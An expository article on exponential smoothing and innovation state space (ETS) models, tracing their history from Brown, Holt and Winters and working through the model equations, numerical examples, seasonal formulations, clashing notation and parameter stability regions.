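# Innovation state space models and exponential smoothing

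## Exponential smoothing before it had a statistical model

Exponential smoothing is a family of methods for forecasting a series from its own past values. The forecaster keeps a running estimate of the series' level and, where needed, its trend and seasonal pattern, and uses the latest forecast error to correct these estimates each time a new figure arrives. The methods date from the 1940s and 1950s, and for decades people used them as plain arithmetic, with no agreed statistical model. Innovation state space models, which statisticians developed from the 1980s onwards, provide such a model. In these models, a single random shock in each period affects both the observation and the underlying level, trend and seasonal pattern.

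### Basic terms

A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as monthly sales or daily share prices. Here y_t is the observation in period t. The forecast origin is the last period for which the forecaster has data, and the horizon h is the number of periods from the origin to the target period. With monthly data up to March, a forecast for June has a horizon of 3. Writers on inventory control often call the horizon the lead time.

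The one-step forecast error is the observation minus the forecast made for it one period earlier. If the forecast for April was 100 and the actual value was 110, the error is +10. Forecasters hope that these errors behave like white noise, meaning uncorrelated random values with mean zero and constant variance. If positive errors tend to follow positive errors, past observations contain information that the method is not using.

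A point forecast is a single number. A forecast distribution gives a probability for every range of values that the future observation might take, so it also provides prediction intervals, such as a range that should contain the future value 95% of the time. Anyone who holds stock needs to know the spread of this distribution to decide how much to order beyond the expected demand. A shop that orders exactly the expected demand will run out in about half of all periods if demand is as likely to land above the forecast as below it.

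### A weighted average with falling weights

Two crude forecasts are always available: the average of all past observations, which reacts very slowly to change, and the latest observation, which reacts to every accident. Simple exponential smoothing lies between them. Winters (1960), in *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages*, described it as a weighted average of sales in the current period and the forecast previously made for that period:

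ℓ_t = α y_t + (1 − α) ℓ_{t-1}

The level ℓ_t is the forecaster's estimate after seeing period t. Because this simplest version has no trend or seasonality, ℓ_t is the forecast for period t + 1 and every later period. The smoothing parameter α is between 0 and 1.

The previous level was itself an average of the same kind, ℓ_{t-1} = α y_{t-1} + (1 − α) ℓ_{t-2}. Substituting it gives

ℓ_t = α y_t + α(1 − α) y_{t-1} + (1 − α)² ℓ_{t-2}

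and repeating the substitution back to the start of the data gives

ℓ_t = α [y_t + (1 − α) y_{t-1} + (1 − α)² y_{t-2} + … + (1 − α)^{t-1} y_1] + (1 − α)^t ℓ_0

where ℓ_0 is a starting value that the forecaster has to choose. Each observation gets (1 − α) times the weight of the one after it. This geometric decline is the discrete counterpart of exponential decay, hence the name. With α = 0.3 the weights run as follows.

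| Age of the observation, in periods | Weight | Total weight so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the newest) | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.510 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.657 |
| 3 | 0.103 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.832 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.882 |
| 9 | 0.012 | 0.972 |

The two newest observations carry just over half the weight, and after ten periods the starting value accounts for less than 3% of the forecast.

Every past observation affects the result, yet the forecaster stores only one number, the current level, whereas a twelve-month moving average needs twelve. This was a serious advantage for the users Winters had in mind, firms that forecast sales of tens or even hundreds of thousands of products every week or month, by hand or on the computers of 1960. His advice on α was informal. It should be small if the mean of the series changes slowly, so that older observations keep their influence, and larger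 if the mean changes quickly, but not so large that the forecast follows random variation.

The starting value can seriously distort forecasts in a short series. Peter Zehna, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, made this point in *Some Remarks on Exponential Smoothing* (1966). He considered an inventory system with no recorded demand at the start, where a starting value of zero seems natural. After t periods, the weights on the real observations then add up to 1 − (1 − α)^t, which is less than one. If α = 0.3 and a product sells a steady 100 units per period, the forecast after five periods is only 83. Zehna proposed rescaling the weights so that they add up to one.

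### The same method as error correction

Rearranging the terms of the updating equation gives a second form, which OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a section of an online textbook, takes as the starting point for the statistical models:

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t-1} + α (y_t − ℓ_{t-1}) = ℓ_{t-1} + α e_t

Since ℓ_{t-1} was the forecast for period t, the term e_t is the one-step forecast error. The new level equals the old level plus α times the error.

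Suppose the level is 100, α is 0.3 and the next observation is 110. The error is +10, so the level rises by 3 to 103. The weighted average gives the same answer, 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 100 = 103. If the following observation is 98, the error is −5 and the level falls by 1.5 to 101.5.

The second form makes it easier to see that α is the share of each forecast error that the forecaster treats as lasting. In the example, the forecaster adds 3 of the 10 unexpected units to all future forecasts and treats the other 7 as an accident of that month. At α = 0 the level never moves, and at α = 1 the forecast is always the latest observation.

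### Trend and season

Simple smoothing falls behind a series that keeps growing. If sales rise by 3 units every month, the level keeps pace only once α times the error equals 3, so with α = 0.3 the forecasts settle at 10 units too low. Charles Holt added a slope, an estimate of the growth per period. The forecaster adds the slope to the old level before comparing the sum with the new observation, then revises the slope by taking a weighted average of the latest change in the level and the previous slope. A forecast h periods ahead is the level plus h times the slope.

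For seasonal series, the forecaster also keeps one seasonal factor for each month or quarter. Winters preferred to make this factor a ratio, because seasonal swings in sales usually grow with sales. A December factor of 1.2 means that December sales normally run 20% above the level. When a new December figure arrives, the forecaster divides it by last December's factor and uses the result to update the level. The forecaster then updates the December factor by averaging the old factor with the ratio of the new figure to the new level. Where seasonal swings stay the same size whatever the level, Winters recommended factors that add a fixed number of units.

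The method updates the level every period but each seasonal factor only once a year, so a poor initial guess at the factors lingers. Leaving out one component also distorts the others. Winters noted that when a series grows and the method has no slope, the twelve monthly factors begin to add up to more than 12, because they absorb part of the trend.

### From submarine tracking to stock control

Robert G. Brown, an operations research analyst for the US Navy, devised the first version of exponential smoothing in 1944. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, a review of the field, recounts that Brown was assigned to track submarines for fire control. A mechanical ball-disk integrator used his tracking model to estimate the target's velocity and the angle at which a destroyer should fire its depth charges. The model was essentially simple exponential smoothing of a continuous signal. In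 the early 1950s Brown adapted it to data that arrive at intervals, extended it to handle trends and seasonality, and applied it to the demand for naval spare parts. Navy inventory systems adopted it during that decade because it needed much less stored data than moving averages. His 1959 book introduced it to a wider audience.

Holt worked independently of Brown, with support from the Office of Naval Research. His 1957 report, *Forecasting seasonals and trends by exponentially weighted moving averages*, covered series with and without trend and seasonality, and circulated only as a memorandum until it was reprinted in 2004. Its ideas became known through Winters, who tested the full method on sales of a cooking utensil, sales of paint and the number of cellars dug for prefabricated houses. He found it more accurate than the better of two conventional methods, although three series are thin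 evidence. The method is now called Holt-Winters.

Winters chose not to ask which kinds of series the method would be optimal for, and referred the reader to John Muth. Muth's 1960 article showed that simple smoothing is optimal when the level follows a random walk and is observed with noise. Others looked for models behind the more elaborate versions. Theil and Wage, in *Some Observations on Adaptive Forecasting* (1964), formulated a probabilistic model and chose the weights that minimise the mean squared error under it. Harrison did related work on customer demand in *Exponential Smoothing and Short-Term Sales Forecasting* (1967).

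### Ad hoc, or a special case?

These efforts did not convince all statisticians that the methods were sound. Zehna complained that Brown's second book, published in 1963, was practically the only source on the subject, and that nearly all its results held only after a long run of data, a condition the book mentioned in passing if at all. He showed that Brown's estimates of level and slope for a series with a linear trend are biased when the series is short.

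A more far-reaching criticism came from users of autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models. These models describe a series, usually after taking differences between successive values, in terms of its past values and past shocks. In *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures*, Ledolter and Box (1976) proved that Brown's methods give the smallest mean squared error only if the data come from a narrow subclass of ARIMA processes. They could find no reason why real series should belong to that subclass. They also disliked the automation that Winters had valued, because it left no room for human judgement about the particular series.

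Their main example was the daily closing price of IBM shares. Brown had proposed fitting a quadratic curve to the recent prices, giving older prices less weight. His one-step forecasts had a mean squared error of 187, against 92 for an ARIMA model chosen by inspecting the correlations in the data. The correlation between successive errors was 0.71 under Brown's method and zero under the ARIMA model, so his errors were far from white noise. The comparison is strong evidence against quadratic curves but much weaker evidence against smoothing in general, because the ARIMA model was of the type that Muth had matched to simple exponential smoothing. Simple smoothing with α close to 1 would have produced nearly the same forecasts.

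Still, the criticism prevailed for a time. Gardner later recalled that when he published his first survey in 1985, many people thought exponential smoothing should be disregarded, either as a special case of ARIMA or as an ad hoc procedure with no statistical rationale.

In 1985, Ralph Snyder of Monash University developed a class of linear models with one source of randomness. In *Statistical Foundations of Exponential Smoothing* (1988), he described how closely their equations resemble the error-correction form. If the shock that disturbs the observation also moves the level by α times its size, the model's equation for the level has the same form as the forecaster's updating rule. Snyder found it surprising that this resemblance had gone largely unnoticed.

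No ARIMA model reproduces the forecasts and updating equations of Winters' method with seasonal ratios. Ord, Koehler and Snyder (1995), in *Estimation and Prediction for a Class of Dynamic Nonlinear Statistical Models*, found a nonlinear model with one shock whose updating equations match those of Winters almost exactly, and published a journal version in 1997. The result weakened the objection that exponential smoothing was a special case of ARIMA, because Winters' method was widely used and had no ARIMA equivalent. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2000), in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*, published in a journal in 2002, then matched every method in an extended catalogue to a state space model. By 2005 Gardner judged the one-shock models the most important theoretical advance in the field in twenty years. Results and notation were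 still scattered over many articles until Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008) collected them in the book *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*.

### What the recipe leaves out

On their own, the updating equations produce only point forecasts. They do not specify a probability distribution, so they have no likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density, for continuous data) that a model with given parameter values assigns to the observed data. A forecaster can still try several values of α and keep the one with the smallest squared errors. But adding a slope or seasonal factors gives the method more freedom to fit the past, and the usual criteria for deciding whether a better fit justifies the extra parameters are based on the likelihood.

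Users of the methods still needed to measure spread, so they improvised. Brown used the mean absolute deviation, the average size of the errors regardless of sign, largely because forecasters could also update it by smoothing. Zehna thought it was a poor measure of variability and objected that Brown never mentioned its drawbacks.

A common rule in inventory control estimated the typical error in total demand over the next h periods as s√h, where s is the root mean squared one-step error. The rule assumes that future values are uncorrelated and that forecast errors do not grow with the horizon. Both assumptions contradict exponential smoothing. A forecaster who raises every later forecast by 3 units after a surprise of 10 is treating part of that surprise as permanent. Next month's surprise should then also partly persist, so errors over the h periods are positively correlated and tend to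 grow with the horizon. Ord and colleagues called the rule flawed and included it in their comparisons only because practitioners used it so widely.

The difficulty was worse for the seasonal ratio method, because the width of a sensible interval depends on the season. If December sales are several times those of February, the December forecast will usually miss by more units. Chris Chatfield and Mohammad Yar proposed a procedure for such intervals in 1991, but Ord and colleagues thought that even this procedure left forecasters with imprecise rules for choosing the error variance.

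## How one random shock updates level, trend and season

All the linear models in this family share one pair of equations:

y_t = w′x_{t-1} + ε_t

x_t = F x_{t-1} + g ε_t

The vector x_t holds the states, the unobserved quantities that the model carries from one period to the next. These are the level and, where needed, the slope and the seasonal effects. In the observation equation, on the first line, w′x_{t-1} is a sum of last period's states weighted by w. In the state equation, on the second line, the matrix F carries the old states into the new period, and each entry of g is the share of the shock ε_t that goes into the corresponding state. The shocks are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance σ². Adding this assumption about the shocks to the error-correction equations turns the forecasting method into a statistical model.

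Statisticians call ε_t the innovation because it is the part of the observation that is unpredictable from past data. The same ε_t appears in every equation, so the models are also called "single source of error" models.

The code ETS(Error, Trend, Seasonal) identifies each model. The error is additive (A) or multiplicative (M), the trend is absent (N), additive (A) or damped (Ad), and the seasonal pattern is absent, additive or multiplicative, which makes 18 combinations. Some software also allows multiplicative trends, which raises the number to 30. Svetunkov (2023) gives this count for his own program in *Smooth forecasting with the smooth package in R*. Only the six models with additive errors and no multiplicative component are linear. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald (2007) list the matrices for all six in *The admissible parameter space for exponential smoothing models*.

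### Level, slope and damping

ETS(A,N,N), the model behind simple exponential smoothing, has a level and nothing else:

y_t = ℓ_{t-1} + ε_t

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t-1} + α ε_t

Here w = 1, F = 1 and g = α. When α = 1, the series is a random walk, in which each observation equals the previous one plus a new shock.

April's observation depends on the level at the end of March, ℓ_{t-1}, which is fixed before April begins. The shock is therefore the one-step forecast error, y_t − ℓ_{t-1}, which then updates the level for April.

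ETS(A,A,N), the model behind Holt's method, adds a slope b_t:

y_t = ℓ_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + ε_t

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + α ε_t

b_t = b_{t-1} + β ε_t

The coefficients fit into a small table, with the new quantities down the side and their ingredients along the top.

| | ℓ_{t-1} | b_{t-1} | ε_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_t | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ_t | 1 | 1 | α |
| b_t | 0 | 1 | β |

The first two entries of the top row are w′ = (1, 1). The four entries below them are F, and the α and β in the last column are g. In the row for ℓ_t, the 1 under b_{t-1} adds the slope to the level every period, which is how the series grows when there are no shocks. The 0 in the bottom row means the previous level has no effect on the slope.

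A straight line is a bold forecast at long horizons. ETS(A,Ad,N) shrinks the slope by a damping parameter φ, between 0 and 1, at every step:

y_t = ℓ_{t-1} + φ b_{t-1} + ε_t

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t-1} + φ b_{t-1} + α ε_t

b_t = φ b_{t-1} + β ε_t

| | ℓ_{t-1} | b_{t-1} | ε_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_t | 1 | φ | 1 |
| ℓ_t | 1 | φ | α |
| b_t | 0 | φ | β |

Only the column for the old slope changes, so w′ = (1, φ), F has rows (1, φ) and (0, φ), and g stays the same. Setting φ = 1 gives Holt's model, and setting φ = 0 removes the slope, which leaves simple exponential smoothing.

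Setting all future shocks to their mean of zero and applying F repeatedly gives w′F^{h−1}x_t as the forecast made in period t for h periods ahead. For Holt's model this is ℓ_t + h b_t, and for the damped model it is ℓ_t + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) b_t. With a level of 100, a slope of 2 and φ = 0.9, the first three forecasts are 102, 104 and 106 for Holt's model and 101.8, 103.4 and 104.9 for the damped model. Holt's forecasts continue to rise without limit, while the damped forecasts level off towards 118.

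### Adding the seasons

Let m be the number of seasons in a cycle, 4 for quarterly data. ETS(A,A,A), the additive Holt-Winters model, is

y_t = ℓ_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + s_{t-m} + ε_t

ℓ_t = ℓ_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + α ε_t

b_t = b_{t-1} + β ε_t

s_t = s_{t-m} + γ ε_t

The observation uses the seasonal effect from the same quarter of the previous year. But the general equations allow x_t to depend on only one earlier state, x_{t-1}, so the state vector has to hold the last four seasonal effects until each is needed. For quarterly data, it therefore has six entries, which are the level, the trend and the four seasonal effects.

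| | ℓ_{t-1} | b_{t-1} | s_{t-1} | s_{t-2} | s_{t-3} | s_{t-4} | ε_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_t | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ_t | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | α |
| b_t | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | β |
| s_t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | γ |
| s_{t-1} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s_{t-2} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s_{t-3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top row gives w′ = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), the six rows below it give F, and g = (α, β, γ, 0, 0, 0)′. The seasonal effects form a queue. The model uses the oldest effect, s_{t-4}, in the observation, adds γ times the shock to it and puts the result at the back of the queue as s_t. The last three rows move the other effects one place forward without changing them, because their entries in the shock column are zero.

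### Two quarters by hand

Suppose a quarterly series has a level of 100, a slope of 2 and seasonal effects of +10, −5, −15 and +10 for quarters 1 to 4. The smoothing parameters are α = 0.3, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. The next two observations are 118 and 99.1.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 100 + 2 + 10 = 112 | 103.8 + 2.3 − 5 = 101.1 |
| Observation | 118 | 99.1 |
| Shock | +6 | −2 |
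| New level | 100 + 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 103.8 | 103.8 + 2.3 − 0.3 × 2 = 105.5 |
| New slope | 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 2.3 | 2.3 − 0.05 × 2 = 2.2 |
| New effect for that quarter | 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 10.6 | −5 − 0.1 × 2 = −5.2 |

In the second quarter, the level rises even though the shock is negative, because the slope adds 2.3 and the correction subtracts only 0.6. The forecasts for the following four quarters are 92.7, 119.9, 122.7 and 109.1.

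The first shock changes later forecasts. The observation of 118 raised the forecast for the second quarter from 100 + 2 × 2 − 5 = 99 to 101.1. This rise of 2.1 is (α + β) × 6, since both the level and the slope went up. The forecast for the first quarter of the next year rose by more, from 120 to 123.6. That forecast includes the higher slope four times and the higher first-quarter effect, so the rise is (α + 4β + γ) × 6 = 3.6.

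The model always divides a surprise between level, trend and season in the same proportions, whatever its cause. Sales of 118 might reflect a permanent gain in customers, faster growth, a stronger first quarter or a single large order, and each would call for a different revision. A single observation isn't enough to identify the cause, so α, β and γ are compromises that suit the average surprise in the series.

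After the two updates, the sum of the seasonal effects has risen from zero to 0.4. In *Distributional Holt-Winters*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a zero sum only for the starting values. They restate the classical method before extending it to series in which each observation is a whole probability distribution. They point out that adding a constant to the level and subtracting it from every seasonal effect leaves the forecast unchanged, a redundancy that matters for the stability of the states.

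### Why the states are exact

The level is unobserved, yet the hand calculation involved no estimation of it after the start. Given the starting states and the parameters, each new observation yields the shock by subtraction,

ε_t = y_t − w′x_{t-1}

and the shock yields the new states through the state equation. The forecaster then repeats both steps for the next period. No uncertainty about the states builds up along the way, because the only random quantity in each period is one that the data reveal. If the level had a random shock of its own, separate from the noise in the observation, a single forecast error could not disclose both.

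Substituting the first step into the second removes the shock altogether:

x_t = (F − g w′) x_{t-1} + g y_t

For ETS(A,N,N), the level update is ℓ_t = (1 − α) ℓ_{t-1} + α y_t, the weighted average used in the original form of exponential smoothing. In the larger models, every state is also a weighted sum of past observations plus a term that depends on the starting values.

The calculation is exact only if the starting states, parameters and observations are correct. In practice the forecaster has to estimate the starting states and parameters, and an error in either carries over into the later states. Recorded sales can also differ from true demand. If the shop in the example had only 115 units in stock in the first quarter, it would record sales of 115 when demand was 118. The computed shock would then be 3 instead of 6, and the level would be 102.9.

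Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado (2024), in *Tobit Exponential Smoothing, towards an enhanced demand planning*, measured how much such capped data can bias forecasts. They simulated 10,000 series with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and capped every value at a fixed limit. With the limit at 120, ordinary ETS forecasts were 1.6 units too low on average. With the limit at 90, which caps more than two thirds of the values, they were 13.9 units too low. The proposed correction compares recorded sales with the sales expected given the limit, then adjusts the size of the update according to the probability that demand stayed below the limit. This brought the average error to within 0.1 unit of zero in both cases.

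The harm can also compound. In an experiment with daily sales of hobby goods in Wisconsin, Pedregal and colleagues let each forecast determine the next day's stock. When they set the stock to cover demand on 70% of days, one poor forecast led to lost sales. The low sales figures lowered the next forecast and therefore the next order, and the forecasts from ordinary ETS never recovered.

### Building larger models from blocks

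The table for ETS(A,A,A) contains two smaller models. The rows and columns for level and slope are those of Holt's model, and the seasonal rows and columns form a separate block. The entries of F that would connect the two blocks are all zero.

Seeger, Rangapuram and colleagues (2017), in *Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, turned this into a general procedure for demand forecasts at Amazon. The procedure combines components by stacking their state vectors, stacking their w and g vectors, and placing their F matrices along the diagonal of a larger matrix with zeros elsewhere. The point forecast is then the sum of the components' forecasts. (Their models also include a separate noise source for the observed counts, but this does not affect the stacking.) The components remain linked because the same shock ε_t updates every block,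 scaled by that block's g vector.

Seeger and colleagues give each seasonal effect a fixed place in the state vector instead of moving it through a queue. Monday's effect is always the first entry, Tuesday's the second and so on. F is therefore the identity matrix, which leaves every state as it was, but w and g change from day to day. On a Tuesday, the only non-zero entry of w is the one for Tuesday, and only Tuesday's effect receives a share γ of the shock.

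This layout makes unusual calendars easy to handle. In hourly data, a day-of-week effect applies 24 times a week, so each hour's shock gets a weight of only γ/24. A forecaster who expects working days to behave alike can give them one shared effect, with a weight of γ/5 on each day's shock, and keep separate effects for Saturday and Sunday. This reduces the number of states from seven to three, which lowers the risk of fitting noise and shortens the computation.

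The conventional form keeps a separate state for every period of a seasonal cycle, so long cycles make its matrices large. Half-hourly electricity demand has a daily cycle of 48 periods and a weekly cycle of 336. A model with level, slope and both cycles has 386 states, and F has almost 149,000 entries, nearly all of them zero. Svetunkov reports that the conventional form takes a lot of computation once the cycle length m exceeds 24. His program stores each component's past values outside the matrices and looks up the one it needs, one period back for the level and the slope and m periods back for a seasonal effect. This does not change the model or its forecasts. For ETS(A,A,A), it reduces w′ to (1, 1, 1), g to (α, β, γ)′ and F to three rows, (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

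### Several cycles, and seasons made of waves

With two seasonal cycles of lengths m₁ and m₂, the observation equation gains one term:

y_t = ℓ_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + s⁽¹⁾_{t-m₁} + s⁽²⁾_{t-m₂} + ε_t

Each cycle has its own smoothing parameter, so the daily pattern can adapt quickly while the weekly pattern changes slowly. Gould, Koehler and colleagues developed innovation models of this type in *Forecasting time series with multiple seasonal patterns*, with additive and multiplicative seasonality, and applied them to hourly data on utility loads and traffic.

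One effect per season still requires a great many states for a long cycle, and it requires the cycle to be a whole number of periods. A year has about 52.18 weeks, so weekly data do not meet this condition. Trigonometric seasonality avoids both difficulties by describing the pattern as a sum of smooth waves, called harmonics. The first harmonic completes one oscillation per cycle, the second completes two, and so on. For harmonic j the model keeps a pair of states, the current height of the wave, s_{j,t}, and a companion, s*_{j,t}, which the model needs in order to work out where the wave goes next:

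s_{j,t} = s_{j,t-1} cos λ_j + s*_{j,t-1} sin λ_j + γ₁ ε_t

s*_{j,t} = −s_{j,t-1} sin λ_j + s*_{j,t-1} cos λ_j + γ₂ ε_t

where λ_j = 2πj/m is the angle that the wave covers in one period. Nothing here requires m to be a whole number.

The quarterly pattern +10, −5, −15, +10 can be written as the sum of two harmonics. For m = 4 the first harmonic turns a quarter of a circle each period, so the cosine of its angle is 0 and the sine is 1. If its pair of states starts at (12.5, −7.5) and there are no shocks, the height of the wave runs through 12.5, −7.5, −12.5 and 7.5, then repeats. The second harmonic alternates between −2.5 and +2.5, starting at −2.5. Adding the two gives the original pattern. Leaving out the second harmonic would give a smoother approximation with fewer states.

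Using harmonics saves very few states for quarterly data. For hourly data with daily, weekly and yearly cycles, separate effects would require 24 + 168 + 8,766 states, while five harmonics per cycle require 30. However, a few harmonics cannot reproduce an abrupt pattern, such as a one-day holiday peak. A shock to a harmonic also changes the seasonal forecast for most of the year, whereas with separate effects a surprise in March changes only the March effect.

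*Forecasting time series with complex seasonal patterns using exponential smoothing* (De Livera and Hyndman, 2022, a repository copy of work published in a journal in 2011) combines these waves with a Box-Cox transformation and autoregressive moving average (ARMA) terms. The transformation raises the data to a power or takes logarithms to make their spread more even. The ARMA terms capture short-lived correlation that the other components leave in the errors. The resulting model is called TBATS, for trigonometric seasonality, Box-Cox transformation, ARMA errors, trend and seasonal components.

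All of this still fits the two general equations. tsmodels' *The Innovations State Space Model*, the documentation for the R package tsissm, gives the full matrices. The sines and cosines become a block of F, and recent ARMA errors and shocks become extra states. Outside variables, such as temperature, enter the observation equation as another weighted sum. The package's main differences from the older tbats program are that it accepts errors that are not normal and shocks whose variance changes over time, and that it can try every combination of components, where tbats uses an automated shortcut.

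### Parameters with the same name and different meanings

Gardner complained of an "appalling variety of notation" in this field. Two of these differences can cause wrong forecasts when someone copies parameter values from one program or article to another.

The first concerns the slope. In symbols, Holt's original update is

b_t = (1 − β*) b_{t-1} + β* (ℓ_t − ℓ_{t-1})

The level has just changed by b_{t-1} + α ε_t. Substituting this gives b_t = b_{t-1} + αβ* ε_t, so β = αβ*. In the worked example, β is 0.05 and β* is 0.167. A reader who took 0.05 for β* would raise the slope by 0.09 after the shock of 6, instead of the correct 0.3. Using 0.167 as β would raise it by 1. When β* ranges from 0 to 1, β ranges only from 0 to α. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald replaced αβ* with a single β because this keeps the set of admissible parameter values bounded, and noted that the models do not change. Papers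 do not use the asterisk consistently, as Jiang and colleagues write β* as plain β and Gardner writes it as γ.

Similarly, many versions of the method update the seasonal component by comparing the new observation with the new level, which already includes a share α of the shock. If γ* is the seasonal weight in those versions, then γ = (1 − α)γ*, so the example's γ of 0.1 corresponds to a γ* of 0.143.

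The other difference is when damping begins. In the damped model above, φ applies from the first step ahead, so over h periods the slope contributes φ + φ² + … + φ^h times b_t. OTexts' *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* gives the same formula, as do the tsissm matrices. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald instead leave the slope undamped for the first step and damp it from the second, as the state space catalogue of 2002 did. Their w′ is (1, 1) and their F has rows (1, 1) and (0, φ), so the slope contributes 1 + φ + … + φ^{h−1} times b_t. With a level of 100, a slope of 2 and φ = 0.9, their first forecast is 102 and their long-run limit is 120, compared with 101.8 and 118 in the model above.

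Gardner objected to the later start because the standard damped method had a good record and he saw no statistical reason to alter it. He added that the new version only seems to project more trend, because the fitted parameters might differ between the two. The case for this caveat is stronger than he suggested, since the two versions are the same model for any φ above zero. If the slope in the version that damps from the first step is redefined as φ b_t, the equations become those of the later-start version, with φβ in place of β. When φ is 0.9, for example, a slope of 2 and a β of 0.05 in the first-step version correspond to a slope of 1.8 and a β of 0.045 in the later-start version, and every forecast agrees. The two can still give different forecasts if a program restricts β to values below α, which allows slightly different models in each version, or if it sets the starting slope by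 a fixed rule.

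## Which smoothing parameters give stable forecasts

Every calculation with these models starts from states that the forecaster must guess or estimate. If the smoothing parameters are suitable, the effects of a poor starting value and of each old observation fade as new data arrive. Otherwise, these effects last forever or even grow.

### How the past fades

The effect of old data is easiest to see in the form of the state equation that has no shock in it:

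x_t = (F − g w′) x_{t-1} + g y_t

The 2008 book by Hyndman and colleagues uses the name "discount matrix" for F − g w′, here shortened to D. Applying the equation repeatedly, back to the start of the data, gives

x_t = D^t x_0 + g y_t + D g y_{t-1} + D² g y_{t-2} + … + D^{t-1} g y_1

An observation enters the states through g, and D multiplies its contribution in each later period. By period t, D has multiplied the starting states t times.

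Suppose two forecasters use the same data and parameters but start from different states. The observations cancel when we subtract one set of states from the other, so after t periods the gap between them is D^t times the original gap. The eigenvalues of D determine whether the gap closes. If the original gap is an eigenvector of D with eigenvalue λ, D multiplies it by λ each period, so after t periods it is λ^t times the original. For real λ, the gap shrinks toward zero if λ is between −1 and 1, stays the same size if λ is 1 or −1, and grows if λ is outside that range. If λ is complex, the gap swings between positive and negative, and it fades if the modulus of λ (its distance from zero) is below 1.

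Hyndman, Akram and Archibald call a model stable if every eigenvalue of D is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Stability is equivalent to invertibility of the matching ARIMA model, and Gardner noted that writers often use the two words interchangeably. A stable model can still produce an unbounded series. When α = 1 in the level model, D is zero and the starting value stops affecting the forecasts after one observation, yet the series is a random walk.

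### Values of α above 1

For ETS(A,N,N), D is the single number 1 − α, so the model is stable when α is between 0 and 2. An observation of age j has weight α(1 − α)^j in the forecast.

| Age of the observation | α = 0.3 | α = 1.5 | α = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the newest) | 0.300 | 1.500 | 2.200 |
| 1 | 0.210 | −0.750 | −2.640 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.375 | 3.168 |
| 3 | 0.103 | −0.188 | −3.802 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 4.562 |
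| 9 | 0.012 | −0.003 | −11.352 |
| Starting value, after 10 periods | 0.028 | 0.001 | 6.192 |

At α = 1.5 the weights alternate in sign but halve in size with each period back in time, which is a faster decline than at α = 0.3. At α = 2.2 they grow by 20% in size with each period back, so the oldest data matter most. If a series stays at 100 and the starting level is 101, the next three forecasts are 99.5, 100.25 and 99.88 with α = 1.5. With α = 2.2, they are 98.8, 101.44 and 98.27, and after 20 periods the forecast is 38 units too high.

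With α = 1.5, a surprise of +10 raises the level by 15, so the next forecast is 5 units above the latest observation. This makes sense if one rise tends to lead to another. In the level model, the change between two periods is

y_t − y_{t-1} = ε_t + (α − 1) ε_{t-1}

Successive changes in the series are positively correlated when α is above 1 (0.4 at α = 1.5) and negatively correlated when α is below 1 (−0.47 at α = 0.3). A large fitted α can also be an accident of the sample. Pritularga, Svetunkov and Kourentzes, in *Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models*, warn that smoothing parameters estimated from short series are often needlessly large, which makes forecasts overreact.

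Excluding values of α above 2 does not reduce the range of series the model can describe. A series generated with α = 2.2 has the same correlations between successive changes as one generated with α = 1.83 and a shock variance 1.44 times as large. No amount of data could distinguish the two, so the forecaster can use the stable version, α = 1.83.

### The trend model

For ETS(A,A,N), the rows of D are (1 − α, 1 − α) and (−β, 1 − β). Its two eigenvalues are

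λ = ½ [2 − α − β ± √((α + β)² − 4β)]

Both eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size when 0 < α < 2 and 0 < β < 4 − 2α. The limits on α follow because the product of the eigenvalues, 1 − α, must also be smaller than 1 in size. At β = 0 one eigenvalue is exactly 1, because the forecaster never corrects the slope and any error in its starting value remains. At β = 4 − 2α one eigenvalue is −1, and the error changes sign every period without shrinking.

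The eigenvalues are complex when (α + β)² is less than 4β, and an error in the starting states then oscillates. McClain and Thomas, in *Response-Variance Tradeoffs in Adaptive Forecasting* (1973), found that commonly used smoothing parameters fall in this region. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.05, the values from the earlier hand calculation, the cycle is about 38 periods long, and the error shrinks to about 0.1% of its original size after one cycle. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.02, the cycle is 45 periods long, and about a third of the error remains after one cycle. Low values of α can therefore produce slow, visible waves in the forecasts even though the model is stable.

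### The usual limits

Most users restrict the parameters much further, to 0 < α < 1 and 0 < β < α. The limit on β keeps Holt's β* between 0 and 1.

| Model | Usual limits | Stable region |
|---|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N) | 0 < α < 1 | 0 < α < 2 |
| ETS(A,A,N) | 0 < α < 1, 0 < β < α | 0 < α < 2, 0 < β < 4 − 2α |
| ETS(A,Ad,N) with φ = 0.9 | 0 < α < 1, 0 < β < α | −0.11 < α < 2.11, −0.11α < β < 2.11(2 − α) |

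For all three models, the usual region lies inside the stable one, so a forecaster who stays within the usual limits doesn't need to check for stability. For the undamped trend model, the stable region has eight times the area of the usual one. Damping widens the stable region a little further and allows slightly negative values of β, because φ shrinks errors in the slope even without corrections from the data.

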